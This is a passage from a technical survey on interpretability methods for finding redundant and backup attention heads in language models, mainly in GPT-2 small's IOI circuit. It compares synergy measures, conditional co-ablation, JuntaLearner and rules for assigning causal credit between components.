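Uniqueness $U_i$ is the gain from adding the component in its least favourable context. Redundancy $R_i$ is how far its gain can fall below its standalone gain, and synergy $S_i$ is how far its gain can rise above it.

| Component | Smallest gain | Standalone gain | Largest gain | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
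|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Each XOR input (squared error) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

These profiles describe the toy model well. P does 2 points of work that B cannot do, and either can do the other 8. But they do not divide the behaviour. P's three numbers add up to 10 and B's to 8, for a total of 18, because the shared 8 points appear in both profiles. The numbers for the XOR inputs add up to 3/2, when only 1/2 is available.

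A profile can also fail to show that a head has a backup. Heads C and D are perfect replacements for each other, but C adds nothing on its own because it needs A. C's smallest and standalone gains are both 0 and its largest gain is 10, so its profile shows 10 points of synergy and no redundancy. Head A has the same profile, even though nothing can replace it. This matters for transformers because backups often depend on earlier heads, as the backup name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads.

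Aghilar and colleagues also define a version for pairs, which does separate redundancy from synergy. Synergy is the largest positive pair score in any context, and redundancy is the size of the most negative one. C and D have a redundancy of 10 and no synergy, while A and C have a synergy of 10 and no redundancy. If a pair cooperates in one context and is redundant in another, both numbers can be large, which a single average could not show.

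Even two numbers cannot separate redundancy from synergy when they cancel within a context. Suppose either of two heads is enough on half of the prompts and the model needs both on the other half. Averaged over all prompts, each head alone scores 5 and the two together score 10, exactly as if they were independent. Scoring each prompt separately would reveal the difference here, but only because the redundancy and the synergy occur on different prompts.

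Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, study this cancellation in the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi. With two sources, its redundancy and synergy are the positive and negative parts of a single number, so at least one of them is always zero. Their example is an AND gate with two random input bits. Each input carries 0.311 bits of information about the output, and the two together carry 0.811, which is 0.189 more than the sum. Hi-Fi gives a synergy of 0.189 and no redundancy, while MMI, another standard measure, gives a synergy of 0.5 and a redundancy of 0.311. Both results fit all the measured quantities, and Van Santen and colleagues conclude that claims about the mechanism need assumptions from outside the data.

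Extremes are also harder to estimate than averages. If a sample misses the context in which a component adds least, the estimate of its uniqueness will be too high. Even if every coalition's payoff is accurate to within $\epsilon$, uniqueness can be wrong by $2\epsilon$, and redundancy and synergy by $4\epsilon$.

In one test where the inputs' true roles were known, the method found synergy far more reliably than redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on data with eight inputs, including a redundant pair, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. The estimates for pairs had a correlation with the true roles of 0.91 for synergy but only 0.26 for redundancy. This may be because the networks learned to use just one of the two redundant inputs, so the trained models contained no redundancy.

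### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 small. They chose ten heads from the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate token head 3.0 and previous token head 4.11. They mean-ablated every subset of these heads, giving 1,024 coalitions, and left the rest of the model active. The payoff was the logit difference, averaged over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts and also ran a version with 26 heads. The table gives average synergy and redundancy for some pairs of groups.

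| Pair of groups | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
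| Duplicate token and name mover | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |

The clearest results fit the known circuit. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads matches the AND-gate interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured. Duplicate token and induction heads signal the repeated name by different routes, so some redundancy between them makes sense. But the ten-head result for these two types comes from a single pair, and with 26 heads their synergy and redundancy are nearly equal.

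Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and in one passage they say the results confirm this, but their ten-head averages show the opposite for both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Adding more heads reversed the balance between redundancy and synergy in five of the twelve combinations of groups they list. For most of these, the groups had changed, but the S-inhibition group consisted of the same four heads both times. Whether those four heads look redundant or synergistic therefore depends on which other heads the experimenter includes.

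The ten heads also included none of the eight documented backups. An experiment can show redundancy between two heads only if it ablates both, so this one could not show the circuit's best-known redundancy, which is between the name movers and their backups. The backups stayed active in every coalition and could respond whenever the name movers were missing.

The larger run included five of the eight, and all five had more synergy than redundancy. Head 10.6 scored 0.654 for synergy and 0.031 for redundancy. Heads C and D show the same pattern. When the other heads are ablated too, a backup's standalone gain is small and cannot fall much further. The run also left out 10.2, one of the two backups that responded most to losing the name movers, and included three heads outside the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Since 26 heads have 67 million coalitions, the run presumably sampled them, so the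 true extremes may lie further apart.

Negative name mover 10.7 has the highest redundancy in the larger run, 3.068. It raises the logit difference by 1.052 on its own and lowers it by 2.016 in its worst context. No other head has taken over its work in that context. Its effect has reversed, which fits its tendency to suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. Pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head also scored as strongly redundant, although the two have different functions and neither can replace the other.

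Name mover 9.6 has a similar problem in the ten-head run. Its redundancy is 1.368, but it contributes only 0.153 on its own, so most of that redundancy reflects harm the head does in other contexts. Aghilar and colleagues attribute its negative uniqueness to backup behaviour, though Wang and colleagues classed 9.6 as a primary name mover.

The paper's main finding is that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 have activation patching scores near zero but show substantial synergy. Its patching score is the standalone gain, which is measured by restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. Most studies instead ablate one head in an intact model, so the finding doesn't show that those studies would miss these heads.

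### Synergy scores from attention patterns

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores redundancy and synergy without ablation, using the entropy of the positions that heads attend to most. The score for a pair is the mutual information between the two heads, which measures how well one head's most-attended positions predict the other's and can never be negative. The score for a triple can be positive or negative, and Bouchaffra interprets negative values as redundancy. On 500 mathematics word problems, every triple tested in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama had a negative score.

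This result seems to reflect the sample size. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer scored 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. Any two heads would get that score if each produced a different record for every problem, because either record would then identify the problem and so determine the other. Three such heads would have a triple score of −6.215, even if they had nothing in common except reading the same text.

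Bouchaffra also pruned heads with low scores. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity on the word problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When 12% or fewer of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less. These results are some evidence that the scores can rank heads for pruning, but they don't test whether the pairs are redundant, because the ranking combines each head's own entropy with its pair scores.

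Even an accurate measure of dependence between attention patterns would not show whether one head can replace another. In the IOI task, name mover 9.9 and negative name mover 10.7 have similar patterns at the final "to" but opposite effects on the logit of "Mary".

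## How can dormant backups be found?

Philosophers of causation use the term "preemption" for cases where one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw clearly caused the breakage, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead.

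The example is a problem for the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. Lewis later acknowledged that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Ablating a component of a network applies the same test to that component, and Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation therefore misses causes in a predictable way.

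Mueller distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, in which both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it. Two neurons would overdetermine an output if both were active and their combined signal was well past the point where the next step stops responding to further increases. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so single ablations would miss both. Under preemption, the primary's activity suppresses the backup's contribution, which appears only when the primary is removed.

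Mueller counts GPT-2's backup name movers and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption. In 2024, he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when components had the same effect, their contributions would usually add up, so each would have a measurable effect of its own.

Researchers disagree about which component preemption hides. Mueller says that an ablation would find the primary but miss the backup. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) say in *Slaying the Hydra* that the primary's effect disappears, as Suzy's does. The answer depends on how completely the backup takes over. Removing the toy primary P loses 2 of its 10 points, so a careful experimenter would notice it. Name mover 9.6 would not stand out, because ablating it in the intact GPT-2 small improves performance on the task. Mueller adds that researchers usually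 keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can discard a primary with a small effect.

Mueller objects to accepting these omissions for the sake of searching a huge network, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. A search that misses redundant components would then give a biased as well as incomplete picture of how models work.

Testing every combination of components would reveal dormant backups, but there are far too many combinations to test. Mueller considers preemption easier to handle than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others start to matter. Overdetermination doesn't provide an initial set of components to ablate, so he recommends both ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones.

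### Comparing noising with denoising

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the two directions into a search procedure. It treats a circuit as a graph in which each connection, or edge, runs from a sender to a receiver, and it sorts the edges by how the senders combine. It keeps the AND and OR gates of Heimersheim and Nanda and adds the ADDER gate, at which each sender contributes separately.

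| Gate | Edges found by noising | Edges found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Some or none |
| OR | Some or none | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

Depending on how it works, a search may find some dormant backups or none. A greedy search with noising tests one edge at a time and removes those that seem unnecessary. It can remove the first edge of a two-sender OR gate without changing the gate's output, but the second edge is then essential, so the search keeps it. Attribution patching misses both edges because it calculates every score from the intact model, where neither seems to matter.

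The usual test of a circuit, whether it reproduces the model's output, doesn't reveal a missing backup. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates' results. A circuit can reproduce the output with the edges from $A_1$, $A_2$ and only one of $A_3$ and $A_4$. Researchers prefer small circuits, so they have a reason to leave out the other. Chen and colleagues therefore also test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour fails. To pass that test, a circuit needs the edges from both $A_3$ and $A_4$, but only one of those from $A_1$ and $A_2$.

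Chen and colleagues run a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must be about equally strict. If one drops a weak ADDER edge that the other keeps, the comparison will assign the edge to the wrong gate, so they also introduce a score for this mismatch. They report that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths with different functions that the task requires.

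The labels are less reliable when a backup restores only part of the loss. Noising gives 2 points for P and 0 for B, and denoising gives 10 for P and 8 for B. With a threshold of 1 point, both searches find P but only denoising finds B, so P would be labeled as part of an ADDER gate and B as part of an OR gate. With a threshold of 3 points, both would be labeled as part of the OR gate.

Both searches can miss a fully dormant backup. Denoising inserts the backup's output from the clean run, where the primary component kept it inactive, so the inserted output is inactive too. Denoising therefore suits overdetermination better than preemption. Mueller's proposal to inject a high activation could reveal such a backup, but the experimenter would have to choose an activation the model never produced on that prompt.

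### Removing the primary first

Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, follows Mueller's suggestion for preemption. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model and again after removing $S$. With $z_K$ for the model's logits when the heads in $K$ are ablated, the two effects and the score are

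$$\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}, \qquad \text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u) .$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ turns a change in logits $v$ into one number. With $p_t$ for the intact model's probability of token $t$,

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t (v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t ,$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting most. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and an ablation lowers only one of their logits by 2, the variance is 1. If it lowers both by 2, the variance is 0, which makes sense because the probabilities haven't changed. The score doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer.

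The comparison is necessary because scores for single components in the intact model can't tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the example that Gong and colleagues use to prove this, $q$ is 1 while the primary is present and 0 after its removal, $b$ is the backup's activation, and the output is

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b .$$

Changing $b$ has no effect while $q = 1$, as if the backup were irrelevant. Once $q = 0$, the output equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes the output.

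Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed set:

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}} .$$

With P as the primary set, B's effect grows from 0 to 8 points, and this increase is the pairwise interaction between P and B. With three name movers in the set, the increase for each candidate is the sum of seven interaction terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum without calculating each term.

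### How well does it find the IOI backups?

Gong and colleagues used the method to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers, and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
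| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, the best intact-model attribution score | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, since that ranking also places heads that were already important high on the list. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model raised the score to 0.941. The same subtraction raised AtP\* from 0.665 to 0.938, so the improvement comes mostly from comparing the model before and after the removal and depends little on using exact ablations. Freezing the normalisation factors helped because it suppressed growth in the scores of unrelated heads. The ranking also scored between 0.961 and 0.974 with mean, resampled or random replacement values.

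Damage alone doesn't explain the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. When they used these as primary sets, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40.

A score of 0.941 still leaves many errors when there are only eight backups to find. On average, about eight other heads rank above each backup. The top eight heads include only four of the documented backups, and the top 20 include six. Some of these errors may come from incorrect labels, since *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that two of the documented backups, 10.10 and 10.1, hardly responded when the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. It contained five dormant heads, three of them from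 the original eight, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on it.

A method that removes nothing scored a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on the original list. It ranks heads by how strongly the size of their outputs correlates with the size of the name movers' outputs. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that measure each component separately. But a high ROC-AUC doesn't show that a method has measured compensation, because a head might be active on the same prompts as the name movers without being able to replace them.

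### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the top eight heads. The first, the freezing test, stops heads from responding to the loss of the name movers. Freezing these heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. However, freezing the heads selected by co-activity lowered it by 1.97, and freezing those selected by AtP\*, which included none of the documented backups, lowered it by 1.36. Freezing shows that a set's response matters to the answer, but a larger drop doesn't mean that the set contains more backups.

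The completeness test compared how much the logit difference fell when the name movers were removed from the whole model and from a circuit running alone. The two drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit lacked backups, by 0.30 with the documented backups, and by 0.24 with the eight heads from conditional co-ablation. The difference was smallest, at 0.18, with the eight heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were removed, but only one of those was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response without containing the heads that produce it.

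The last test compared ablating the name movers together with the selected heads to ablating them together with the documented backups. On average, the logit differences were 0.99 apart. Sets of random heads gave 1.24, and the intact model's logit difference is only 2.57, although Gong and colleagues describe 0.99 as a close match. Conditional co-ablation did much better than co-activity (1.79) and AtP\* (2.70), which selected heads whose removal damaged the task in other ways.

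Conditional co-ablation is designed to find replacements, so it also misses one kind of compensation. It ranks heads by how much their effects grow when the name movers are removed, but the effect of negative name mover 10.7 shrinks, and this head contributes more to the repair than any documented backup. To explain the whole repair, a researcher would also need to look at heads whose scores fall.

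The evidence from other mechanisms is much weaker. Gong and colleagues removed one of four groups of heads (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads), then froze each remaining head separately to measure how much of the repair depended on it. They tested each group with three kinds of prompt, which gave 12 cases. The rank correlation between these measurements and the conditional score was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and close to zero for duplicate token heads. A researcher could not use the score to predict which individual heads carry the repair in these cases.

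Conditional co-ablation also had no clear advantage on induction in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads together with ten more chosen by each method, then divided the damage by the damage when the ten extra heads were random. The average ratio, with each model family counted equally, was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for AtP\*, which used only the intact model. The conditional comparison may have added little because few of the important heads were dormant.

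### Pinning the components that would respond

Another way to deal with preemption is to stop the backup from responding. In the theory of actual causation that Joseph Halpern set out in a 2016 book, a witness is something an analyst holds fixed while testing a cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw has an effect again.

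Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this to noising. They patch a set of components $M$ and pin a set of later components $W$ to the values they take on the clean prompt. With $Y$ for the logit difference, $a$ for the clean prompt and $a'$ for the corrupted one, the effect is

$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y\big(a, M(a), W(a)\big) - Y\big(a, M(a'), W(a)\big) .$$

All other components recompute as usual. Researchers rarely know in advance which witnesses to pin, so the paper averages over many choices of $M$ and $W$.

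In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which misleadingly made the backups seem more important. The average with witnesses included reversed this ranking, giving the name movers 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Pinning thus reveals a primary component whose effect was hidden, whereas conditional co-ablation is used to find the backup that hid it.

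Pinning doesn't help with overdetermination, as the two versions of the rock story show if either component alone is worth the full 10 points. In one version, P and B are both active in the clean run, while in the other, B stays inactive until P is missing.

| Intervention | Both active | B silent until P is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise P | 0 | 0 |
| Noise B | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise P | 10 | 10 |
| Denoise B | 10 | 0 |
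| Remove B after removing P | 10 | 10 |
| Noise P with B pinned | 0 | 10 |

If B is already active, pinning it keeps it active, and removing P still has no effect. Patching P and B together would reveal the redundancy in either version, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also search over sets of components.

### Learning which sets to patch

The search method in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) is called JuntaLearner. It gives every attention head a trainable number that controls how likely the head is to be included in a set, and then proceeds as follows:

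1. Draw several sets of $k$ heads by adding random noise to the numbers and taking the $k$ highest.
2. Patch each set on the same batch of prompt pairs, pinning some later heads if desired, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
3. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads whose inclusion would increase the damage.
4. Reduce $k$ in stages. For GPT-2 small, the default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
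5. Rank the heads by the gradients they received during the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

The early stages can detect effects that single ablations miss. When either of two components, P or B, is enough on its own, the gradient for B is zero while P is active but becomes large in any run where P is patched. A random set of 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads includes a given head about 14% of the time and both heads in a given pair about 1.8% of the time. The later stages help separate the important heads from others that happened to be drawn with them.

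Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduce two measures for the resulting circuits. Kill is the damage from patching the circuit, as a fraction of the damage from patching all the heads. With $Y_K$ for the average logit difference when the heads in $K$ are patched,

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{Y_\emptyset - Y_C}{Y_\emptyset - Y_{\text{all}}} .$$

The 26-head IOI circuit would score 1.29 by this formula, because ablating it does more damage than ablating every head. The net score is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage that patching the same heads does to other tasks. A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 and an average damage of 0.2 to other tasks has a net score of 0.7. Subtracting the average damage penalises a method for selecting heads that the model needs for every task.

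They tested five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying a repeated sequence and tracking which object is in which box. The table shows results averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
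| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single-head patching, size of effect only | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

At its default settings, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching heads one at a time. Its tuned results look stronger, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried between 24 and 76 configurations for each model and task, then chose among them using the same scores shown in the table. Accounting for the sign of a single-head effect raised kill by 0.08, and switching to JuntaLearner added another 0.01. If strong backups among attention heads were common in these tasks, a method that ignores them should have done much worse than one that finds them. Either such backups are uncommon here or JuntaLearner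 also misses most of them.

Matryoshka Attribution also learns a ranking by patching sets of components, but it keeps the chosen set and patches everything else. This may explain why it did nearly as well as JuntaLearner on faithfulness but worse on kill. A set can support a behaviour alone without including the backups that would preserve the behaviour if the set were removed.

Witnesses can't explain JuntaLearner's small lead, because none of the three default settings pins any. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their training runs to separate the effects of the settings. They estimated that pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. They suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but did not investigate this. Starting with large sets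 and shrinking them improved all three scores on every model, compared with training on single heads throughout.

Pinning may do harm because it also blocks useful effects. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by steering the name movers. If an experimenter patches an S-inhibition head while holding every later head at its clean value, the name movers still attend to "Mary", and most of the effect disappears. Pinning every later component would leave only the direct effect to measure. Researchers could avoid this by pinning only the backups, but they would first have to know which heads those are.

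### What each search needs

Comparing noising with denoising requires pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and two circuit searches instead of one, so its running time depends on the search method the researcher uses. JuntaLearner also needs prompt pairs, as well as a right and a wrong answer for each, but no prior knowledge of the circuit. Its running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, whereas exact patching takes longer the more heads a model has. On Llama's slowest task, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes and exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as exact patching.

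Conditional co-ablation doesn't need corrupted prompts or known answers. It measures each candidate twice, so the IOI circuit takes 283 runs over the set of prompts, compared with 141 for ordinary ablation. With 48 prompts, Gong and colleagues finished the calculation in 6 seconds on GPT-2 small and 6 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B.

Its main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set. An incomplete set can be enough, since the IOI backups were ranked just as well with only one of the three name movers. A wrong set is a bigger problem. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74, and replacing the name movers with the circuit's induction heads lowered it to 0.36. In a model whose backups nobody has documented, the analyst could not calculate the ROC-AUC and so could not use it to detect the mistake.

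The primary set would usually come from a circuit search, and repeated searches can return different circuits that perform equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most searches select. This makes the result more stable but could remove components needed to find backups. If each search keeps one of two equivalent routes at random, each route appears in about half the searches, and a majority rule may discard both.

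Even a correct primary set can be too small to reveal the backups. Suppose any one of three components is enough for a behaviour and the analyst knows only the first. Removing it and then ablating either of the others changes nothing, because the remaining component still produces the behaviour. Both backups score zero, so the first round gives no reason to add either to the primary set and repeat the method. JuntaLearner could find all three by patching them together, but at the start of training only about one in 430 of its sets of 20 heads would contain them all.

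## What share should a mechanism receive when another would have replaced it?

Once a search has found a primary component and its backup, a researcher still has to decide how much of the behaviour each one accounts for. The toy components P and B score 10 points together, 10 with P alone, 8 with B alone and 0 with neither. Five reasonable rules credit them differently:

| Rule | P | B | Question it answers | Use it suits |
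|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the intact model | 20% | 0% | What do we lose if only this component goes? | Predicting the result of one deletion |
| Restore alone | 100% | 80% | What can this component do without the other? | Choosing what to keep when pruning |
| Remove with the backup held dormant | 100% | 0% | What produced the score in the intact model? | Explaining what ran |
| Shapley value | 60% | 40% | What does it add on average over all orders? | Dividing a fixed total |
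| Remove both as one group | 100% jointly | | What has to go for the behaviour to go? | Removing a capability |

Keeping B inactive gives P all the credit only if B is also inactive in the intact model. If B is already active there, P gets 20% of the credit.

Using the wrong rule can lead to bad pruning decisions. Suppose an engineer deletes every component whose removal lowers the score by 2 points or less. Both P and B qualify, and deleting them lowers the score to 0. Measuring again after each deletion would prevent this, because P's effect rises to 10 once B is gone. Restoring each component alone would also show that P is the better one to keep.

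A developer who wants to remove a capability can make the opposite mistake. P gets 100% of the credit when B stays dormant, which fairly describes what produced the intact model's answer. But deleting P would leave 8 of the 10 points, because B would then become active.

The Shapley value suits someone who doesn't know how much of the network will be missing. If every number of missing components is equally likely, P adds 6 points on average.

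### The same rules in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 small allow the same comparison for two real groups of heads, the three name movers and their eight documented backups. Ablating all eleven heads lowers the model's logit difference by 1.30 points, which is the total to divide between the groups.

| Rule | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from the intact model | 0.28 (22%) | 0.30 (23%) |
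| Restore alone | 1.00 (77%) | 1.02 (78%) |
| Remove with the backups frozen | 0.85 (65%) | not measured |
| Shapley value | 0.64 (49%) | 0.66 (51%) |
| Remove both as one group | 1.30 (100%) jointly | |

The name movers' share ranges from 22% to 77%, even though every figure comes from the same model and task. The 0.85 is the 0.28 lost by removing the name movers plus the further 0.57 lost by freezing the backups. This is less than 1.30 partly because the backups already contribute in the intact model, and freezing them preserves that contribution.

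The name movers and the backups have nearly equal shares wherever the table has figures for both. A researcher who regards the name movers as the main mechanism would need a rule that stops the backups from responding. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the name movers ranked above the backups only in an average over runs with some later heads held fixed.

### Degree of responsibility

Another rule comes from the study of causation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to say that none of the votes caused the victory. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as

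$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that voter. In an 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch sides to make the vote 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Something that is not a cause at all gets 0.

The definition applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't, so using it for P and B requires a threshold. Suppose the behaviour counts as working at 5 points or more. Either component can then sustain it alone. P becomes decisive after one change, the removal of B, so P gets 1/2. B gets 1/2 for the same reason.

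This treats the two components as if both had acted. If B was silent in the intact model, the analysis can represent that by making B's output a separate variable. Holding that output at its actual, silent value doesn't count as a change, so P is decisive with $k = 0$ and gets 1. B gets 0 because it could become decisive only after P is removed, and the definition then also requires the behaviour to survive when B's output returns to its silent value.

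An analyst might object that the network would never leave B silent after losing P. Chockler and Halpern let the analyst rule out unreasonable combinations of values like this one. P's degree then falls back to 1/2 and B's remains 0.

| Description of the toy, threshold of 5 points | P | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both components act | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B is silent, and the analyst may hold it silent | 1 | 0 |
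| B is silent, but the analyst may not hold it silent without P | 1/2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 9 points, B could never sustain the behaviour, so P would get 1 and B would get 0 in every row. Raising the threshold from 5 to 9 can therefore double P's responsibility without any change in the network.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no single right causal model. He considers this an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the world better. Researchers can disagree in this way about whether it is legitimate to hold B silent.

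Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. They add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election. They also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If eight backup heads could each sustain a behaviour alone and all were active, the primary head's degree of responsibility would be 1/9, but it would be 1/2 if the researcher counted the eight backups as one component.

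The measure is better suited to describing how robust a system is. Chockler and Halpern note that a degree of 1/3 means the outcome survives the failure of any two components, and that a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which the measure was better at predicting how people assign responsibility within groups than a simple test of whether the outcome would have changed. Because these experiments concern human judgement, they don't show which division is right for a network.

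### Loss or logit difference

Even under a single rule, the same components can receive very different percentages, partly because of the scale used to measure their effect. Removing the name movers causes 22% of the drop in logit difference caused by removing all eleven heads. Converting the average logit differences to losses, with the formula for a choice between two answers, lowers this share to about 13%, because the loss curve is flatter near the intact model. The conversion is rough, since the loss at an average logit difference isn't the average loss, but it shows the direction of the effect.

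An ablated model's loss can be measured against the intact model's output, as Li and Janson (2024) do in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, or against the correct answer, as other researchers do. A component that causes a mistake gets credit under the first measure and a negative score under the second.

### What replaces the component

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without a component. They distinguish two ways an ablation does harm: deletion, which removes information the component supplied about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, replacing a name mover's output on a prompt about Mary with its output on a prompt about Alice makes later components lose the information about Mary and receive a signal for Alice.

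Their method, optimal ablation, minimises spoofing by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, and $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement gives an average of the losses from different constants, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

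On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If such a component received 30% of the credit for some fixed amount of loss under zero ablation, it would receive about 3% under optimal ablation.

This is a strong argument against treating raw damage as a measure of the information a component provides, but it doesn't settle how to credit P. Optimal ablation lets the other components respond, so it will favour a value that activates B. Suppose one replacement activates B and does 2 points of damage, while another keeps B inactive and does 10. Li and Janson's definition counts the extra 8 points as spoofing, but someone explaining what ran in the intact model would count them as P's contribution.

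*MIB* (2025), the benchmark on which Edin and colleagues tested their gradient method, includes optimal ablation as an option for finding circuits. This method starts with each component's mean output as the replacement value and adjusts that value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It optimises each component's value separately, so the values may not be the best ones when a circuit search ablates many components together.

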